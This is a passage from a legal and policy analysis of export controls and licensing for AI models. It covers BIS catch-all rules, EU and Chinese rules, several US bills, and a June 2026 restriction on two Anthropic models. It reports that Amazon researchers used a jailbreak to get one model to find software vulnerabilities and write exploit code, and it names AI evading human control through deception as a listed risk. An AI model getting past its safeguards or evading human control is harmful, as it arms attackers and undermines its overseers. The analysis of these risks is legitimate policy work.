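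Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024) explains that each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence and how BIS will review applications, from case-by-case assessment to a presumption of denial. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct an individual notice. Officials can give it orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. If a shipment is already on its way when the notice arrives, the exporter must stop until it has a licence. A company that ignores a letter violates the EAR just as if it had ignored a published licence requirement.

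BIS also sends milder "red flag" letters, in which it identifies a suspicious customer. The recipient must investigate and resolve the concern before filling that customer's order. For an AI company, such a letter could be the first sign that an apparently ordinary account belongs to a weapons programme.

Officials can act faster by sending letters than by writing a regulation. BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022 before it published that October's controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in that report objected that letters covered unlisted items and did not treat all companies equally. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) describes another round, which affected exports to China of chip-design software, certain chemicals and machinery.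 The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied a licence requirement to whole AI models at a single company.

The same powers allow BIS to inform everyone at once by publishing a rule. It did so in October 2022 for US persons who help make advanced chips in China. CSET points out that this put help with chip factories on the same legal footing as help with nuclear weapons. BIS could use the same authority to name an AI service that "could involve" support for a weapon, although such a rule would start to look like a published list.

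### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) explains how the catch-alls apply to chips used to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A licence may be required if someone knows that the model will be used for military intelligence or to help with weapons of mass destruction.

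The statement covers a company that exports advanced chips to a cloud provider for such training. It also covers a data centre that gives a new user access to chips it already has, or changes what those chips are used for, when this counts as a transfer under the EAR. US persons, such as an American engineer, may need a licence for any service that assists the training, even if they never ship a chip or handle the finished model.

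This extends end-use control by one step, since the chip helps to make a model and the model then helps with a weapon. Such control is manageable if the customer is training a system to analyse radar images for a military intelligence unit. It is much harder for a general chatbot, which has no single end use during training. A cloud provider may have no way of knowing whether the army's intelligence staff will use the chatbot later.

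BIS also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List, its list of organisations subject to special licence requirements, if they train models that could support these uses. It may do so even if they don't know of any such use and haven't violated the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that this could punish parties whose work has no other connection to the EAR. The warning gives foreign data centres a strong reason to turn away customers whose work they don't understand, including harmless ones.

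The policy statement is not a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the May guidance still gives exporters "knowledge", which can trigger a licence requirement. The guidance makes it harder for a chip seller to say that it was unaware of the general risk, but it gives the seller little information about a particular customer.

Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security Policy Statement on Controls* lists the statement as adopted in May 2025 and shows no later change as of April 2026. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers some of the same chip exports without requiring knowledge of a weapons purpose. The policy statement is still more relevant to providers of training services, because its third category doesn't require a chip export.

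### The European and Chinese catch-alls

EU law leaves more of the decision to officials than US law does. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter of an unlisted dual-use item needs a licence if the national authority informs it that the item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. In the United States, an exporter with that knowledge needs a licence even if no official has told it so.

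Article 4 also allows member states to require a licence when an exporter has only grounds for suspicion. An AI supplier that receives a worrying message from a customer could therefore have different duties in different EU countries. The military part of Article 4 mainly concerns countries under an arms embargo. It covers building an item into military equipment and using certain items to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. It probably doesn't cover software that only helps an army plan its food deliveries.

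China's catch-all is worded more broadly. The State Council's dual-use regulations, in effect since December 2024, require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know or has been notified by the Ministry of Commerce that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. The requirement also covers terrorist uses and risks to China's national security and interests.

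The Chinese clause covers services as well as goods and technology, so it could apply to access to a hosted model even if the customer never receives the weights. Under the "should know" wording, officials can also penalise an exporter for missing something it should have known. The reference to national security and interests gives officials wide discretion over AI that has no connection to weapons. A company outside the four fields may therefore find the Chinese catch-all harder to predict than the American one, which names its end uses and users in more detail.

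### The 2024 proposals to widen the American rules

In July 2024, BIS proposed rules that would have closed much of the gap for ordinary military customers. The proposal relied on a December 2022 law that allowed BIS to control US persons' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. The earlier law had referred only to military intelligence.

BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have extended the military section to every item subject to the EAR and to every country under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. Supplying the truck-routing program to any unit of the Chinese army would then have required a licence. BIS also proposed a separate category for organisations that support military end uses, such as arms manufacturers, but that control would have excluded EAR99 items.

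The proposed intelligence rule was wider still. It would have covered the intelligence services of 45 countries, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed*. It would also have covered companies performing functions for those services. An American software firm might have needed a licence to send an ordinary update to a telecoms company that it knew carried out surveillance for the state.

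The proposed change to the rules for US persons might have been the most useful one for AI. At present, an American who helps a Chinese army unit adapt a downloaded model comes under section 744.6 if the unit does military intelligence or the work concerns one of the listed weapons. The proposals would have covered support for the army more generally. Some of this support already needs State Department permission under separate rules on helping to develop or use weapons. Rapa, Kashdan and Saslow, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Expanded Export Controls*, note that BIS would have excluded clerical work, advertising and legal advice from its definition of support.

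As an example of the problem with this breadth, Akin Gump notes that sending an American toothbrush to a Chinese military end user would have required a licence, even for ordinary use. The proposed controls were also unilateral, so a foreign competitor with no American inputs could have made the sale instead. Comments closed in September 2024, but BIS had not put the proposals into force by September 2026. Its overview of part 744 from that month still lists the old countries and the old limit on items for the military section.

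### Whether catch-alls are the neglected tool for AI

A CSET paper argues that debates about AI pay too much attention to lists of items and restricted customers. It notes that the weapons catch-alls date from the early 1990s, when officials wanted to control widely available products that could still help someone build a weapon. Much AI software fits that description. A catch-all also means regulators don't have to decide in advance which models are dangerous.

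In CSET's example, a foreign company plans to send an American AI model to another company abroad, and BIS fears that the recipient will use it to develop a missile. Even though the model is not on any control list, BIS can inform the first company that it needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. CSET also says that applying the rules on US persons to work with open-source models raises no "prior restraint" problem under the First Amendment, because the government is regulating what a person does with the model, not restricting its publication.

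The regulation supports part of this argument. Section 744.6 exempts published information and fundamental research from its provisions on chip manufacturing, but the exemption expressly doesn't limit the section's main weapons prohibitions. The constitutional point is less certain, because a court might still regard support as speech if it consists of explaining to someone how to adapt a model.

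The argument works best when a supplier knows its customer. A chatbot provider may have millions of foreign users who give little more than an email address. Suppose it has ten million such users and one in a million is working on a chemical weapon. The provider can then be almost certain that it is serving some weapons developers, about ten in all. But the probability that any particular user is one of them is only one in a million, far below any ordinary meaning of "high".

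The definition of knowledge doesn't expressly say whether awareness about a whole group of users is enough. BIS's guidance refers to abnormal circumstances in a transaction, which suggests the provider should consider each customer separately. If awareness about a group were enough, almost any popular software would need a licence, since someone will misuse it. On the more plausible reading, a provider that answers a dangerous question from an apparently ordinary user hasn't broken the catch-all rule.

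A supporter of catch-alls could reply that AI providers can learn more about how customers use their products than most exporters can. A machine-tool maker usually can't see what a customer does with a lathe after delivery, but a company hosting a model can examine the requests it receives. It could check the identity and purpose of customers who want access to sensitive functions, and monitor other accounts for signs of weapons work, such as repeated questions about stabilising a nerve agent from an account registered to a bakery.

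This helps, but the present rules give companies a reason to monitor less, because they must resolve any red flags they find. The ban on self-blinding bars a company from cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business, but it doesn't clearly require the company to start monitoring. It is also unclear from BIS's guidance whether an automated filter's alert counts as information reaching the company before a person has read it. A licensing rule for AI applications could settle both questions by requiring customer checks and specifying which alerts need human review.

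BIS can use is-informed letters to tell a provider what it doesn't know about a user, but only if the government has identified that user. The letters work well for a front company that intelligence officers are already watching. For an unidentified user, BIS could require a licence for the whole service, but then every legitimate foreign customer would also have to wait for a licence.

The missile section offers a more targeted way to deal with what an exporter doesn't know. A similar rule for AI could require a licence when a provider knows that a customer in certain countries is engineering dangerous pathogens but can't establish why. The provider would still have to know what kind of work the customer was doing, so the rule would miss someone who split the project into harmless-looking questions across several accounts.

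## US bills that would license AI by hazardous capability

Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed several ways for the government to examine an AI model before anyone uses it, if the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks. The government could do this even though the provider may know very little about its customers. These proposals come closest to a separate licensing regime for dangerous AI, but Congress had passed none of them by September 2026.

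### The 2024 Senate framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, an outline for later legislation on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI. It would apply only to models that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Reed's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that these models were "still yet to be developed".

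Under the framework, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a covered model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft. They would then need a licence to release it. A low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use. These tiers resemble the conditions on an export licence, which can also restrict who receives an item.

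The senators suggested four possible regulators without choosing one: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of agencies modelled on the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that the framework should also cover systems that people can't control. A regulator that considers only the framework's four threats could license a model that is poor at chemistry but hard to shut down.

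### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. It would have authorised $50 million for the office and required it to coordinate with BIS, the Energy Department and other agencies.

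The bill kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and added radiological risks. Unlike Executive Order 14110, it had no lower threshold for biological models. A protein model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have been above the order's interim reporting threshold but far below the bill's. The bill also would not have required review of the toxicity model, even though it mentions models designed for chemistry.

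Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to run a test designed by the office, send in the results and give written notice. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the developer hadn't done enough to reduce the named risks, it could prohibit the release but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit in each case.

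This is weaker than the licence in the framework. The office may review a model but doesn't have to, and the developer needs no approval if the office does nothing. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to wait during a review, although the Commerce Department could set timelines by regulation. It also has no licence tiers, so it's unclear whether the office could ban an open release while allowing the same model on the developer's servers.

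The test would measure risk against a baseline of what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. Under the usual definition of uplift, a new model that is no more helpful than covered models already available to the public adds almost nothing. Under the bill, it could still show a large increase in risk, because the baseline excludes those models too. The rule would therefore be more stable over time, but the office could block a product whose equivalent anyone can already use.

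Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that skipped the filing would face the fines but not the prison term, because the office wouldn't yet have prohibited its model.

Other provisions on computing power would require chip sellers and cloud providers to check their foreign customers. Owners would have to report data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, enough to reach the bill's training threshold in under twelve days at full speed.

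The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

### The ENFORCE Act

A group of House members took a different approach in May 2024. Their *ENFORCE Act* (2024), led by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR. It had no threshold of computing power. It covered any AI system with capabilities that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, and gave three examples:

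- substantially lowering the barrier for "experts or non-experts" to make, obtain or use CBRN weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control through deception

The CBRN wording closely follows Executive Order 14110, but it covers experts as well as the non-experts mentioned in the order. It could therefore apply to the toxicity model if that model made designing a chemical weapon substantially easier for a trained chemist.

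The ENFORCE Act's definition of a covered system also included systems that someone could foreseeably modify to gain these capabilities, and systems that could reasonably be expected to have them. A system might fall into the second group because it was technically similar to a model in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. The definition applied regardless of safeguards. A chatbot that had the underlying capability but reliably refused to discuss nerve agents would still be covered, though it might pass the Senate bill's review, because officials would ask whether its developer had reduced the risk.

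This definition was temporary. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write its own, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The bill required it to consider "technical and non-technical factors", which could include almost anything.

The bill let the government require licences for exports of covered systems, for transfers within a foreign country, and for other activities by Americans anywhere that supported the design, development or use of these systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) gives the example of making AI companies run security checks before they work with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. However, the clause on Americans' activities doesn't say that a foreigner must be involved, so read literally it could apply to an American engineer working on an American company's model in California. The summary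 doesn't suggest that the sponsors wanted this. The clause's wording follows an existing provision on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

The committee's summary overstated the need for the bill when it said that without it, BIS had "no way" to respond if Americans helped Chinese laboratories build AI capable of advancing bioweapons. Section 744.6 of the EAR already covers support that a US person knows may assist a biological weapon. BIS has also acted against whole models without the bill, first in the AI Diffusion Rule and then in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024) gives a more convincing reason for the legislation: the sponsors wanted to protect future AI export rules from legal challenges.

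The sponsors' position on open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. McCaul told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS could control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". But the bill as introduced contains no exemption for open models, and one clause would have made them easier to restrict. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act limits the president's power to block exports of information, with an exception for information already controlled under an older export law. Congress has since repealed that law, and the bill would have substituted the 2018 act. SC Media described the change as removing obstacles to regulating open-source AI. The EAR's exemption for published software would have remained, but BIS could narrow it because it is in BIS's own regulations.

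The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The act and the Senate bill both lapsed at the end of the same Congress.

### Bills since 2025

The Trump administration at first moved away from such controls. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which had backed the ENFORCE Act, voted 37 to 7 for a bill to make it easier to export American AI systems (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

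Other members of Congress continued to work on mandatory testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release. A Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn also includes a mandatory evaluation programme with penalties. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

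Several House proposals from the summer of 2026 mention weapons capabilities but rely on testing, reporting or emergency powers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a June draft that would have national laboratories and companies assess AI systems for threats including chemical, biological and cyber ones. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, lists capabilities that could materially help someone develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Unlike a licence, that power would apply after something had gone wrong.

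*The Frontier Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law and names CBRN weapons. It appears to be the bill that PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees.

The closest successor to the 2024 Senate proposals is a draft by John Thune, the Senate majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats. The senators were also considering letting the Commerce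 Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). As of mid-September, they had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

### Why control of domestic release goes further than export control

| Proposal | Trigger | Fields | What the government controls | Regulator | Domestic use covered? |
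|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate framework, 2024 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, plus general or named purpose | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Release, with duties during training | Undecided | Yes |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Same size and similar purposes; accessible to US users | CBRN and cyber | Release outside the developer's custody | New office in the Commerce Department | Yes, once the developer provides access to others |
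| ENFORCE Act | Capability that poses a serious security risk; no size threshold | CBRN, cyber and evasion of control, as examples | Exports and Americans' related activities | Commerce Department | Not the stated aim, but the wording is unclear |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, as reported | Most advanced capabilities | Biological and nuclear, according to Cruz | Release | Powers for the Commerce Secretary under discussion | Yes |

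The Senate proposals borrow their procedure from export control. A company notifies officials before supplying a product, specialists from several agencies assess the danger, and the government can refuse permission. But export officials also consider where the product is going and who will receive it. A Texas company selling a model to an Ohio hospital normally needs no export license. Under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, that sale would count as deployment, and the developer would first have to test the model and notify the office.

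The bill's definition of deployment also includes access to a model on the developer's own servers, which may not count as an export under the EAR, so it covers most of the ways people use chatbots. The bill would also cover an American who uses an American model to plan a chemical attack in the United States, which an export rule would not.

However, the bill is narrower than export control in that it covers only models accessible to users in the United States. An American company that trained a dangerous model solely for a foreign government would fall under the EAR instead. The office also would not review a model that a developer kept for its own use, although the developer would still have to follow the testing and security standards.

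Congress would need to defend a domestic rule on different legal grounds from export controls. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions. A company denied permission to sell software to other Americans could argue that judges shouldn't give the government the same latitude.

### Objections and replies

The day before the committee voted on the ENFORCE Act, the ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups wrote to its members. They objected that the CBRN, cyber and deception examples didn't limit the definition, because they followed the words "such as by". The government could have controlled an AI system for a security reason that Congress never mentioned. A company would also have struggled to tell whether its model was technically similar enough to a dangerous one.

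The sponsors replied that the bill gave BIS authority without requiring any controls, so officials could write careful rules later. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the bill would immediately burden the whole industry. It does little about vagueness, since companies would have to trust future officials to use a broad power narrowly. The Senate bill is better on this point because it limits the tests to named risks and requires the office to set standard rubrics for judging the results, but the office would still have to decide how much added risk is too much.

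Researchers worry mainly that publishing a model online can count as an export, because it makes the model available abroad. The EAR exempts published software only if people can share it without restriction. The ACLU and its allies pointed out that many "open" models might not qualify because developers trying to be responsible limit them to research or forbid harmful uses. The groups asked Congress to have BIS ensure that the exemption covered open AI systems. They argued that outside researchers need access to models to check them for discrimination, and that earlier AI research had depended on freely available tools such as PyTorch.

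The Senate bill could also affect universities, because it counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular task) as a developer. A laboratory that adapted a very large open-weight model and posted the result would have to test it and notify the office. The sponsors answered that the rules would apply only to the largest and most advanced models. That would exclude most academic projects, which use far smaller models, but the rules could cover more of them as open-weight models grow.

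Cremean warns that controls on AI software may hold back American companies without keeping the technology from anyone. Under the 2018 act, officials deciding whether to control an emerging technology must weigh its development abroad, the effect of controls on American development, and whether controls would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that many software controls would fail this test and that any new ones should be narrow. The ENFORCE Act listed covered AI systems separately from technologies identified through the 2018 act's process, so BIS could apparently have controlled them without weighing those factors.

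The constitutional objection rests on *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Some restrictions could still be lawful, but according to the ACLU letter, the government would have to show that the danger is more than speculative and that the rule is narrowly tailored to it. The letter notes that courts have upheld export controls on technical data about munitions, which cover a much more limited set of information.

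Model weights may get less protection than source code. The letter itself cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that weights only give instructions to machines and that people don't use them to express ideas to one another. The groups replied that the ENFORCE Act covered entire AI systems, including source code. Congress could avoid much of that problem by controlling only the weights.

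The groups also wrote that they knew of no evidence, beyond speculation, that AI appreciably increased CBRN risks. That claim was easier to defend in 2024, before the Amazon study. A government lawyer could cite the study's radiological result to defend a rule on that field, but the study would only weakly support restricting chemical or nuclear models.

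## Controls on whole models and on computing power

Governments can control AI models, or the chips that train and run them, to avoid judging what each customer does with AI. The drawback is that a hospital may need the same permission as a weapons laboratory, because both use the same chips and models. The United States tried this approach three times between January 2025 and November 2026. In the last two attempts, officials still ended up separating harmless users or uses from dangerous ones.

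### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, on terms that varied by country. It also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The entry applied regardless of how the recipient planned to use the model. A developer installing such a model on a foreign customer's servers could have needed a licence even if the customer used it only to translate novels. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule covered only weights, not models as such. Foreigners who sent questions to a model on the developer's own servers received no weights, so the entry didn't affect them.

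The government never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how well the threshold worked. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Morrison Foerster adds that industry and allied governments had protested. It also reports that companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because some of it restated older guidance.

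The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the entry for model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips, and its rule on certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology still applies worldwide. Unless BIS writes a new entry for weights, it can control them only through end-use rules and letters to individual companies.

### The June 2026 letters

BIS had already used such a letter five months earlier. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before providing either version to any foreign person anywhere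 in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The reported concern was hacking, and neither ground depended on a nuclear, biological or chemical danger.

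Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' report prompted the letter. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users, so it disabled both models worldwide and left its older ones running.

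Officials gave their reasons piecemeal. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration's view was that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not taken them seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

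Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a comparison Anthropic ran later, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit.

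If those results are right, the letter denied foreigners almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, at least for this technique. But they come from a company testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models, and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this work. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

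On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The approved organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For the next few days, selected organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use Fable 5. That makes sense if the government was judging the users as well as the model.

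Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

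Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording suggests a licensing decision, although no law required government approval before the model's release.

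### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The most serious legal objection is that Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive the model. Companies took BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that remote access isn't an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that under this position, a company could host dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June, when Lutnick's letter treated remote access to the models as a "release" under export law.

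The government could reply that officials writing in 2009 weren't considering a program that produces working exploits on request. A customer may get more from one such output than from a copy of some ordinary software. This is a fair point, but it supports controlling only the model's dangerous output. Mayer Brown offers a similar reading, in which BIS was addressing what these models could produce, not claiming authority over AI models generally.

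The firm also treats the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks this power, because Congress would have little reason to grant an authority the bureau already had. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes state an existing power explicitly to prevent litigation about it.

It's also unclear what kind of item a model is. The EAR define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify one. The definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, well before anyone was drafting rules for AI systems like these. CSET takes the simpler view that an AI model is American software like any other. That works for a model someone downloads, but if the model stays on the developer's server, the answer still depends on the old advisory opinions.

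The worldwide scope is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, regardless of country or end use. BIS could argue that anyone might pass access on to Chinese intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis. Even so, the firm calls a requirement this broad unprecedented. BIS's argument would also justify worldwide controls on almost any program useful to a spy. Just Security points out that BIS has often sent is-informed letters about chip exports to China, but those letters restricted dealings with specific customers.

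A lawsuit by one of Anthropic's customers might have resolved some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported.

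Legion dropped the case after access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export, and the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

### Acting without a defined hazard

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while the models were still off. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked how developers could tell whether their own systems might be restricted next, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether officials had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires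 for identifying emerging technologies.

Kessler addressed part of this at the July hearing. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve is-informed letters. This is a good answer for section 744.22, which authorizes BIS to send such letters, but a weaker one for the letter's other legal ground, because the members had asked about a notice process in the act itself.

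The case also put pressure on developers to take part in a voluntary programme. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can offer their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although no letter has been reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider the process quite optimal. The arrangement comes close to licensing, but developers have no published standard to test a model against beforehand.

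A power to act quickly is still worth having. BIS acted three days after the release, whereas the review in the Senate's 2024 bill could have taken 90 days. If a model did give foreign intelligence services a new way into computer networks, waiting for a full rulemaking would be reckless. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in statute. Just Security suggests officials may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the administration considers broader safety rules for AI.

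But the order also cut off businesses and governments in allied countries, which Woodward and Rogoyski say had no warning and no contractual remedy. They argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a control meant to keep hacking tools from adversaries can also deprive allies of defensive tools. Because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, they don't claim that the loss left allies immediately exposed. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI.

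A defined hazard category might have reduced that damage. If BIS had required a licence only for foreign access to functions that find and exploit vulnerabilities, Anthropic could have tried to switch those functions off and leave the rest running. That wouldn't have solved everything, because the government's complaint was that the filter around those functions had failed. But officials and the company would at least have been arguing about how reliable a filter must be, and testers can measure reliability.

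Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks on four things:

- how far they take a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks they work for
- how much effort an attack still needs
- how easily someone could find the technique

The first of these is close to uplift, and on the company's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on it. The proposal is still a draft. A regulator would want to set the scores independently, because the companies working on the proposal would have their own products judged by it.

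Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this within export law by identifying the technical parameters that worry it and publishing them under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that aren't yet on the regular list. BIS used this category in 2020 to control software that analyses geospatial imagery. The Defense and State Departments have to agree to an entry, which normally lasts a year unless BIS extends it. Compared with the June letter, an entry would involve other departments and let every developer check its models against the same text.

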